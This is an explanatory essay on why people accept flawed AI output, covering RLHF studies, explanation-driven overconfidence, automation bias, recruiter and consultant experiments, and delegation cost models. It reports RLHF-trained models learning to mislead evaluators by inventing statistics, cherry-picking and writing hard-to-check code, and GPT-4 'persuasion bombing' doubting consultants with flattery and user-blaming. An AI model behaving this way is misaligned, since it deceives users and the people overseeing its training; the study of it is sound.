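Many developers also train models on people's judgments of their output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and training steers the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is well argued, the training rewards well-argued wrong answers.

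Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect under ordinary training, without telling any model to deceive, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it on ratings of similar answers and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two replies. A second small model wrote Python programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked code in a pilot.

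They then hired people to judge the outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All judgements that were wrong, before | All judgements that were wrong, after |
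|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, and most of that increase was undeserved. In one of the reading experiments, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random.

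Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. After training, it argued consistently, picked passages that suited its argument and invented statistics that the readers believed. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's more readable program passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test.

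The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks and their errors misled people far less. This means the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The readers had only three minutes per passage, too little to read several thousand words properly. People who delegate reading are often in that position, but someone with an hour would probably have caught more errors. The models were also tiny by current standards, so nobody can infer from them how often a 2026 model misleads its users. Developers now also train models on rewards that a computer can verify, which leave less room for persuasion on tasks where such rewards exist.

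*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar result with a different measure. It compared a model before and after RLHF and counted empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. After training, more than 80% of the responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test set about marketplace products.

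### Longer explanations and more confidence

An explanation can give people unwarranted confidence in an answer, even when the model wasn't trained on human approval. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The multiple-choice questions were too specialised for most participants, so they had to judge the answers by their text.

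The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants who saw the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which users don't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that did not reach people reading the explanations.

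In another part of the study, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how much doubt it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and more confident after a short one than after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

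Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence, but the models' usual explanations contained few of them. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved. They chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so people who use good models on easier questions would be overconfident less often.

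Newer systems can also show their reasoning, or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard science and maths problems from an Indian university entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers. The shares below follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

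| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their data support a weaker claim. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones rose by 2 to 5, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The explanations probably helped a little, but participants who read the model's full reasoning still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

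### Why polish used to be a better sign

It is reasonable to judge work by how well it is written when a person wrote it. Someone who has misunderstood a contract tends to write about it vaguely, skip the awkward clause or contradict themselves, and a worker who is careless about spelling is often careless about sums. Polished writing takes time and some understanding, so competent people produce it more easily.

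Polish can be weaker evidence that a report is sound when an AI wrote it. In an invented example, 70 of 100 reports are sound and 30 are flawed. If people wrote them, perhaps 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones are polished. That makes 63 sound and 9 flawed polished reports, so a polished report has an 88% chance of being sound. If an AI wrote all 100, nearly every one is polished, so a polished report's chance of being sound is about the overall rate of 70%. A manager who judges the AI's polished reports as if people had written them will overestimate that chance by 18 percentage points. The graders in BCG's brand case were in a similar position when they scored GPT-4 users' wrong notes above other consultants' right ones.

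*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this loss of information in job applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for short contracts. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterward they were not. The paper then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

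Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to it sent more closely tailored letters, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation fell immediately, and it fell more among experienced employers, who gave more weight to workers' past jobs instead.

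### Obvious errors and admitted doubt

Many AI errors are obvious. Anyone can see that a model has miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture, and a programmer who tries to install a software package that doesn't exist will normally get an error message. Such mistakes rarely survive in delegated work, but they waste time. They can also put people off using a system for anything, not just the task it failed at, as Dewey's odder answers did with some parents.

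Newer models also admit ignorance more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge on a scale from −100 to 100. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. In the original version, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

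Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got roughly 59% right and only 5% wrong. When Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer, while Carbon usually declined or gave a partial one. Carbon may therefore be the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, even though it knows less.

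A model's saying it doesn't know is useful only if it does so at the right times. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to decline. At first, every question included the right answer. Two versions of ChatGPT 5.6 almost never declined, the Claude models declined 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which made declining the best response. The models declined only 1.5 to 11 percentage points more often, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them. The rate of declining varied much more from model to model than it did between questions with and without a right answer.

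Models also guess too much when they are told that declining earns substantial credit. Kalai and colleagues told the four models they tested that declining a question would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so guessing would raise the expected score only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. All four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

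A model can decline to answer a question and still make false claims in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The researchers read 64 replies in which the model had correctly declined to explain the concept, and found false or invented claims about related concepts in 11 of them. A reader who has just seen a model admit ignorance may be less suspicious of what it says next.

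Refusals have not stopped models from inventing things in programming either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models named software packages that don't exist. The rates were between 3.6% and 5.0% of all packages named, and the lowest was about the same as the rate for the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the requests and still had the highest rate.

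Plausibility doesn't explain every error that people accept. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented, when a quick search for the case names would have shown that the cases didn't exist.

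## Why people stop checking AI output

In most delegated work, checking takes time now and helps only when the output is wrong, and every correct output makes the next check seem less worthwhile, though the lawyers who filed invented cases may each have had a different reason for not looking them up.

### When a check is worth the time

Suppose an office worker has an AI system write sales reports. Checking a report takes 6 minutes and catches any error. A missed error takes an hour to fix later. Checking then saves time only if more than 10% of the reports are wrong, because 6 minutes is a tenth of an hour.

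The worker doesn't know the AI's error rate and has to estimate it from experience. If they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, after n correct reports in a row they should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(n + 2).

| Correct reports in a row | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | Yes |
| 8 | 10% | Breaks even |
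| 9 | 9% | No |

Even a worker who reasons perfectly will stop checking after nine correct reports. A system that gets one report in five wrong has a 13% chance of starting with nine correct ones. Once the worker stops checking, they notice only the errors that are obvious without a check, so their mistaken estimate of the system's reliability can last a long time.

Plausible errors make a long run of apparently correct reports more likely. If a system gets one report in five wrong and the worker's checks catch only half of those errors, it seems to get one in ten wrong, and the chance of nine apparently correct reports in a row rises from 13% to 39%.

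The person checking may also not bear all the consequences of an error. If an error wastes 15 minutes of the worker's time and 45 minutes of their colleagues' time, checking is worth the worker's time only when the chance of an error is above 40%, so the worker would stop checking after one correct report.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, the lead author of the consultant study, models hiring as a similar trade-off. An AI gives a recruiter an estimate of the chance that a candidate is good. The recruiter can act on it or check, which reveals the truth but takes effort that lowers the recruiter's payoff by C. A right decision is worth 1, and C is less than half of that. The recruiter checks only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1 and the AI puts that chance at 95%, accepting the advice is worth 0.95 to the recruiter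 and checking is worth 0.9. The recruiter accepts, although the firm, which doesn't bear the effort, would prefer a check.

In this theory, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. If the AI is useless and the pool of candidates is evenly mixed, the recruiter always does the work and is always right. If the AI is perfect, the recruiter never does the work and is still always right. Between the two, the recruiter accepts some wrong advice, so accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves.

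The theory assumes that a person who tries will always find the right answer. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and expects the same tension to arise without it. But if the person is less accurate than the AI even when trying hard, extra effort can make the result worse, which seems to have happened in the experiment that tested the theory.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform, paying their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested respondents' mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer.

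He assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three AI tools. One was right about 75% of the time, one about 85%, and one was a benchmark that reported the correct answer. The first two were algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. He told the recruiters in the instructions how accurate their tool was. They judged the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, learning after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, and the recruiters got no feedback on them.

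The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
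| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the better of two imperfect tools spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one, a difference far too large to be chance. They also followed the tool's advice much more often. This is the experiment's best evidence that people take less care when they believe the AI is good.

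The evidence that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' shares of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua emphasises the gap in a score weighted by confidence, which gives 10 to a right decision made with extreme confidence and 1 to a wrong one made with extreme confidence. The group with the better AI scored lower, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis. Two recruiters who choose the same candidates can get different scores, so much of the gap may reflect how sure people felt.

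The group with the better AI spent about as long on each application as the group with no AI, and opened sections of the CV about as often. The difference in time came almost entirely from the recruiters with the worse AI, who spent 50% longer than the other groups. The warning that their AI was often wrong may have made them more attentive, rather than the better AI making the others less attentive.

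Collins (2024) makes a more basic objection in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed its recommendations. They departed from its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications, and the averages imply that they were right in about 8 of those cases and wrong in about 18. Recruiters with the perfect tool rejected 15% of its recommendations, although the instructions said it was correct more than 99% of the time. Less attention would have made both groups more accurate if it had led them to follow the tool more often.

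Recruiters agreed with the worst tool on only 53% of candidates. Two independent judges who are each right about three-quarters of the time would agree on about 63%, so these recruiters disagreed with their AI more often than if they had ignored it. Some may have deliberately chosen against it. Disagreeing did not make them more accurate overall, since they were right in only about half of those cases.

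Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two imperfect tools almost identically. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The eight practice applications could hardly have helped participants tell the tools apart, because a 75% tool gets six of them right on average and an 85% tool gets nearly seven. Collins is more optimistic that the difference in time and effort would replicate.

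Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. The published estimates don't show this for the main task, where that group's advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16. Hiring experience made more difference. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained more from the worst tool than others did, and less from the perfect one, because they were more inclined to overrule it. The groups are small, so these comparisons are rough.

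Popular accounts have overstated the finding. As Collins quotes it, Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". Recruiters with the good AI actually did slightly better than those without AI, though not significantly. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the advantage of the worse AI "clear and striking". It also stresses that Dell'Acqua does not recommend buying worse AI. He does write, however, that firms may get the best combined results from a less accurate one.

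On Big Think, Mollick compares the recruiters to BCG's consultants. The consultants using GPT-4 also spent less time, but their results suffered for a different reason. They could usually solve the case alone and did worse by relying on GPT-4, whereas the recruiters were less accurate than a tool that was 85% accurate and did worse by overruling it. Reduced effort does the most damage when the person knows better than the AI.

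### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people pay attention to machines in cockpits and control rooms. Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when it conflicts with other evidence or one's own judgement.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. It was very reliable but occasionally failed, and participants without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, which Skitka and colleagues call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were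 always correct.

In the brand case, the consultants who accepted GPT-4's answer made errors of commission, even though every consultant's file contained the interviews that contradicted it. The radiologists who accepted false grades made the same kind of error with the mammogram in front of them. A summary that leaves out a contract's awkward clause can lead to an error of omission, because nothing prompts a reader who never opens the contract to look for the clause.

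A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more or less of a task. More automation improved performance and usually reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood less of what was happening. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

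People easily go from asking a language model for information to asking it for a decision, because the two requests can differ by only a few words. For example, someone might ask for a summary of three brands' sales figures, or ask which brand to invest in. With the second request, the person also doesn't see the intermediate steps in which they might have noticed a problem.

Other parts of the older research apply less well to language models. Pilots can often check an automated warning against an instrument, but a chatbot user may have to redo part of the work to check a paragraph. A language model's record is also not a fair guide to its next answer, because people use it for many kinds of task, whereas a cockpit aid does a narrow job. The loss of attention that comes with a reliable machine should therefore do more harm with language models, although Skitka and Onnasch studied neither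 language models nor office work.

Users who doubt a chatbot's answer can also ask it to explain its reasons or check again, which seems like an advantage.

### Arguing with GPT-4

Some of BCG's consultants did this on the brand case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an MIT Sloan article, describes a study of their conversations by Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its recommendation, and some pointed out inconsistencies. GPT-4's replies changed as the questioning went on:

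- After the first doubts, the replies contained more statistics and other material in support of the original conclusion.
- When consultants pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, with the same conclusion.
- If they still objected, the replies combined claims of credibility, further arguments and attempts to build rapport.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Following Aristotle, they sorted the tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The appeals to credibility included apologies that made an error seem minor, conspicuous displays of calculation, and replies that blamed the user, such as one suggesting that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured the original answer. The emotional appeals included agreeing with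 the user's assessment and describing the work as something "we" were doing.

Press accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. In total, 244 consultants had GPT-4 for the brand case, with or without the prompting overview. According to Walsh, the 72 are those who tried to validate its output. The 4,339 prompts probably came from all 244, about 18 each, because 72 people would have had to write about 60 each in a task that took the average consultant with AI about half an hour. If the 72 include everyone who challenged GPT-4, about seven in ten consultants never did.

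The study shows that asking GPT-4 about its own answer was a poor way to check it on this case. It doesn't show how often the replies changed anyone's mind, and Walsh doesn't report how many of the 72 ended up recommending the wrong brand. The case was also designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, which makes any defence of that answer look bad. If the first answer had been right, the same firmness would have been useful. A model that changed its answer whenever a user doubted it would be no better as a check.

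Challenging a model's answer is a useful check only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. If it defended 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its defence would not help the user tell which were right, however many statistics it included. The user would still feel that they had checked the answer.

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study is dated, since it uses GPT-4 from 2023 and appeals to Aristotle. Downes also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says a business student might reasonably defend an analysis against an expert's judgement too. On this view, a language model that defends its answer when told to validate it does what people do in that position.

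The model's age is a serious limitation because developers have changed how they train models since 2023, and a 2026 system may not respond to doubt as GPT-4 did. The objection to the study's correct answer is weaker, since details in the interviews pointed to one brand and most consultants without AI chose it. A real executive could still defend another brand, but GPT-4 based its arguments on a reading that missed those details.

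Downes's remark about the student exposes a problem with the categories. A good human analyst, when questioned, will also show the calculation, cite figures and admit small mistakes. If these count as persuasion, it is hard to tell a sales pitch from an explanation without already knowing that the conclusion is wrong.

Lifshitz argues that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness", and that this makes them affirm users and argue harder when challenged. The conversations can't establish what the designers intended. Training on human approval is a simpler explanation for this behavior.

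The result also seems to conflict with BCG's own account that consultants could solve the case by pushing GPT-4 to reason through it. The kind of push may explain the difference. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model nothing new, while asking how a particular interview remark affects the growth figures directs it to the information it missed. A consultant has to read the interviews before asking the second question.

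### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The consultants varied a great deal in how much of that reading they did themselves. In a related study, many of the same researchers examined the conversations of all 244 consultants and sorted them into three groups. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that, after rounding, 14% were "centaurs", 60% were "cyborgs" and 27% were "self-automators".

Centaurs did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 to get background information, find a method, or improve text they had already written. In one example from *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, published by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, a consultant asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Some centaurs told interviewers they worked this way partly to avoid relying on AI too much.

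Cyborgs worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They broke the problem into steps, gave the model more data, let it draft and analyse, and objected when its output conflicted with their own view. Self-automators pasted all the material into one or two prompts. Of this group, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial changes.

| | Share of consultants | Accuracy of the recommendation | Persuasiveness of the note |
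|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Highest | About equal to cyborgs |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Lower than centaurs | About equal to centaurs |
| Self-automators | 27% | Lower than centaurs | Lowest |

The self-automators behaved like a recruiter in Dell'Acqua's theory who has decided that effort isn't worthwhile. The cyborgs made an effort, but some of their checks didn't work. According to Fortune, some asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then believed its confident justification of a wrong answer.

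The overall results suggest that the cyborgs' accuracy suffered too. About 85 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand. If the centaurs and cyborgs had made mistakes only as often as the consultants without AI, they would have accounted for about 28 of those errors. The other 57 would then have come from about 66 self-automators, an error rate of nearly nine in ten. That is possible, but a good share of the engaged, questioning users were probably misled as well.

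The centaurs were more accurate, but their way of working may not be the reason. The researchers did not assign the styles, and people who do their own analysis may be better at analysis, or may have read the interviews more carefully for reasons unrelated to AI. The study also had only about 34 centaurs. An experiment that assigned some consultants to work as centaurs and others as cyborgs could separate the effect of the method from differences between the people.

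The method would plausibly still help because a centaur on the brand case had already formed a view from the spreadsheet and interviews. The centaur could compare a wrong recommendation from GPT-4 with that view, while a cyborg who started from GPT-4's analysis had to notice what was missing from it. The centaur's approach replaces a check at the end, which people are tempted to skip, with work at the beginning that they can't skip if they want an answer.

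Centaurs gave up some of the time that AI could have saved and learned little about using AI, though they added to their knowledge of the subject. Cyborgs became better at working with AI but gained little knowledge of the subject, and self-automators gained neither. These conclusions about learning draw partly on follow-up interviews, and a single task of an hour or less leaves little time to learn.

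Self-automators may be more common in ordinary offices than in the experiment. Lifshitz points out that the participants were diligent and knew researchers were watching, and that many organisations have far more copying and pasting. The researchers don't object to copying and pasting for routine, low-risk work that AI does well. But someone who takes the first answer without opening the source material is unlikely to notice when a task no longer fits that description.

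## The expected cost of delegating without knowing where AI fails

Someone who pastes every task into a chatbot gains on the tasks inside the frontier and loses on those outside it. Whether they come out ahead depends on how common each kind of task is and how serious the errors are.

### Three factors in the loss

The loss from tasks outside the frontier is the product of three numbers: the share of delegated tasks that lie outside it, the chance that the person accepts a wrong output, and the harm from each accepted error. Suppose an office delegates 200 tasks a month and 20% of them are outside the frontier. The AI gets all 40 wrong, staff accept 60% of the wrong outputs, and each accepted error costs £500. The office then accepts 24 errors a month, at a cost of £12,000.

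Staff would have made some of those errors anyway. If they would get 10% of the 40 tasks wrong without AI, those four errors would cost £2,000, so delegation adds only £10,000. The 19-point gap in the brand case already excludes the errors that consultants made without AI.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply the same structure to automated systems in general. They multiply the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. They argue that organisations work mostly on reducing the chance of failure and neglect the chance that a failure leads to harm, which depends on how quickly someone can notice and stop a mistake.

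Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and the system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. They estimate that faster shutdown controls and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These figures only illustrate the method, because they assumed how many failures would get past the controls. They also worked backwards from the loss to a 98% chance that the installation would fail, and a single failure isn't enough to establish that probability.

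The formula also needs care when people use it for chatbots. Srivastava and Sah assume that the amount of oversight does not affect how often the system fails, but how often it fails can affect the amount of oversight, because people may check less when failures become rare. If an AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10% and its users respond by accepting 80% of the errors instead of 40%, they still accept 8 errors per 100 tasks. The harm must also be averaged over only the errors that people accept. Suppose an AI makes ten errors, and staff catch the five that would have cost £100 each and miss the five that cost £900 each. Multiplying ten errors by a 50% acceptance rate and the £500 average harm of all ten gives an expected loss of £2,500, but the real loss is £4,500.

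### When delegating everything pays

A person who can't tell the two kinds of task apart has only two policies to choose from, delegating everything and delegating nothing. Suppose AI raises accuracy by g percentage points on tasks inside the frontier and lowers it by 19 points on tasks outside, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in the brand case. If a share s of the tasks is outside, delegating everything changes average accuracy by

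(1 − s) × g − s × 19.

This is positive only while s is below g/(g + 19). If g is 10, the break-even share is 10/29, or about 34%.

The table compares the two policies with what someone could gain by delegating only the right tasks. All figures are percentage points of accuracy relative to working alone, with g set to 10.

| Share of tasks outside | Delegate everything | Delegate nothing | Delegate only the inside tasks | Cost of not knowing |
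|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.1 | 0 | +9.0 | 1.9 |
| 20% | +4.2 | 0 | +8.0 | 3.8 |
| 34.5% | 0 | 0 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | −4.5 | 0 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | −13.2 | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the gap between perfect sorting and the better of the two blind policies. The gap is largest at the break-even point. Delegating everything is almost right when nearly all tasks are inside the frontier, and delegating nothing is almost right when nearly all are outside.

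If an error outside the frontier does five times as much harm as one inside it, the 19 points count as 95, and the break-even share falls to 10/105, or 9.5%. A person with 20% of their tasks outside the frontier, who gained 4.2 points before, now loses the equivalent of 11. The break-even share falls only because the two kinds of error differ in harm. If errors did five times as much harm on both sides of the frontier, it would stay at 34%.

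Both inputs are uncertain. The 10 points are an assumption, since the product arm of the BCG experiment measured quality, not accuracy. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* presents the 19 points as the average drop outside the frontier, but they come from the brand case alone. Nobody has measured the share of tasks outside the frontier in an ordinary job, so a manager can calculate the break-even share and still not know whether their staff are above or below it.

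### Tasks along a line

The break-even calculation has only two kinds of task, whereas *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) lets reliability vary continuously from one task to the next. The model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and each task has a number as its correct answer. The AI has the correct answer for some tasks. For any task in between, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two nearest known answers, much as someone might estimate the temperature at three o'clock from readings at noon and six.

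The correct answers wander unpredictably along the line, in what mathematicians call Brownian motion. The further apart two tasks are, the more their answers can differ, and the variance of the difference equals the distance between them. In a gap of length X between two known points, a task at distance d from one end therefore has an expected squared error of

d × (X − d) / X.

The error is zero at both ends of a gap and largest in the middle. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end and 2 at the centre. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6, so it grows with the length of the gap.

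The known points lie at random along the line, with an average of λ (lambda) per unit of length. λ measures coverage, or how densely the AI's knowledge fills the space of tasks. The average gap between known points is 1/λ, so someone might expect the average error to be a sixth of that, 1/(6λ).

This is too optimistic because tasks fall more often in long gaps. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. For the same reason, passengers who arrive at random for irregular buses wait, on average, longer than half the average interval between buses.

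In general, the average gap around a randomly placed task is the average of X² divided by the average of X. With randomly scattered points those averages are 2/λ² and 1/λ, so the gap around a typical task is 2/λ long, twice the average gap. Dividing by 6 gives the expected error:

expected error = 1/(3λ).

Whether that error is acceptable depends on q, the user's tolerance for error. It is the amount of squared error at which using the AI is worth exactly as much as not using it. If a perfect answer is worth B, the person's unaided work is worth B₀ and each unit of squared error costs c, then q = (B − B₀)/c. A user who can't see how reliable the AI is on a particular task should adopt it only if the expected error is no larger than q. Gans writes this as

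R = 3λq ≥ 1.

For example, suppose a perfect answer is worth £100, unaided work is worth £70 and each unit of squared error does £20 of damage, so q is 1.5. Suppose also that λ is 1/6, or an average of one known point per six units of line. A manager who relies on the average gap expects an error of 1 and a gain of 100 − 70 − 20 = £10 per task. Staff actually face an expected error of 2 and lose an average of £10 per task. R is 0.75, so they should not use the AI for everything. A specialist whose unaided work is worth £90 has a q of 0.5 and would need an AI with three times the coverage the others need.

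Gans thinks organisations often make this manager's mistake because a benchmark with one question per subject weights every gap equally. In his model, a firm that trusts such a benchmark adopts AI too early whenever the benchmark error is between half the firm's tolerance and its full tolerance.

The doubling depends on people's tasks being spread evenly along the line. People may instead ask most about subjects that others have written about most, which are also the subjects an AI has learned best. They would then meet smaller errors than a benchmark that weights all tasks equally suggests. Gans (2026) states in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that an organisation loses more than the benchmark implies exactly when the tasks it uses AI for most are those the AI handles worst. An organisation can find out whether this is true of its own use only by looking at its own tasks.

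### What it is worth to see the gaps

Gans calls a user calibrated if they can see the error on each task before deciding whether to delegate it. This user would delegate only the tasks where the error is below q. The table gives average gains per task, where 1 is the benefit of a perfect answer over unaided work.

| R | Delegates everything blindly | Sees reliability and chooses | Share of tasks that this user delegates | Gap |
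|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% | 0.01 |

The gap has an exact formula:

(2/9) × e^(−2R/3) × [R × K₀(2R/3) + (3 − R) × K₁(2R/3)],

where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, standard functions that shrink quickly as the number in brackets grows.

If a perfect answer is worth £30, as in the example, seeing where the AI is reliable is worth about £10 per task at R = 1 and about 30 pence at R = 3. The gap of 1.18 at R = 0.5 is a little misleading, because it assumes that the blind user delegates everything, when under the adoption rule they should decline. A blind user who follows the rule gets 0, which shrinks the gap to 0.18. When blind users follow the rule, the value of seeing reliability peaks at R = 1, just as the cost of not knowing peaked at the break-even share. An employee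 whose firm requires them to use AI can't decline, so the gap of 1.18 applies to them.

Most real users are somewhere between blind and calibrated. They have a rough idea of how likely an output is to be right, and the useful question is how much a wrong idea costs them. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on when a language model should act and when it should pass a decision on, provides a way to calculate this. Its rule weighs the same two costs as the office worker who was deciding whether to check sales reports. The model should escalate when the chance of being right is below

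1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong action).

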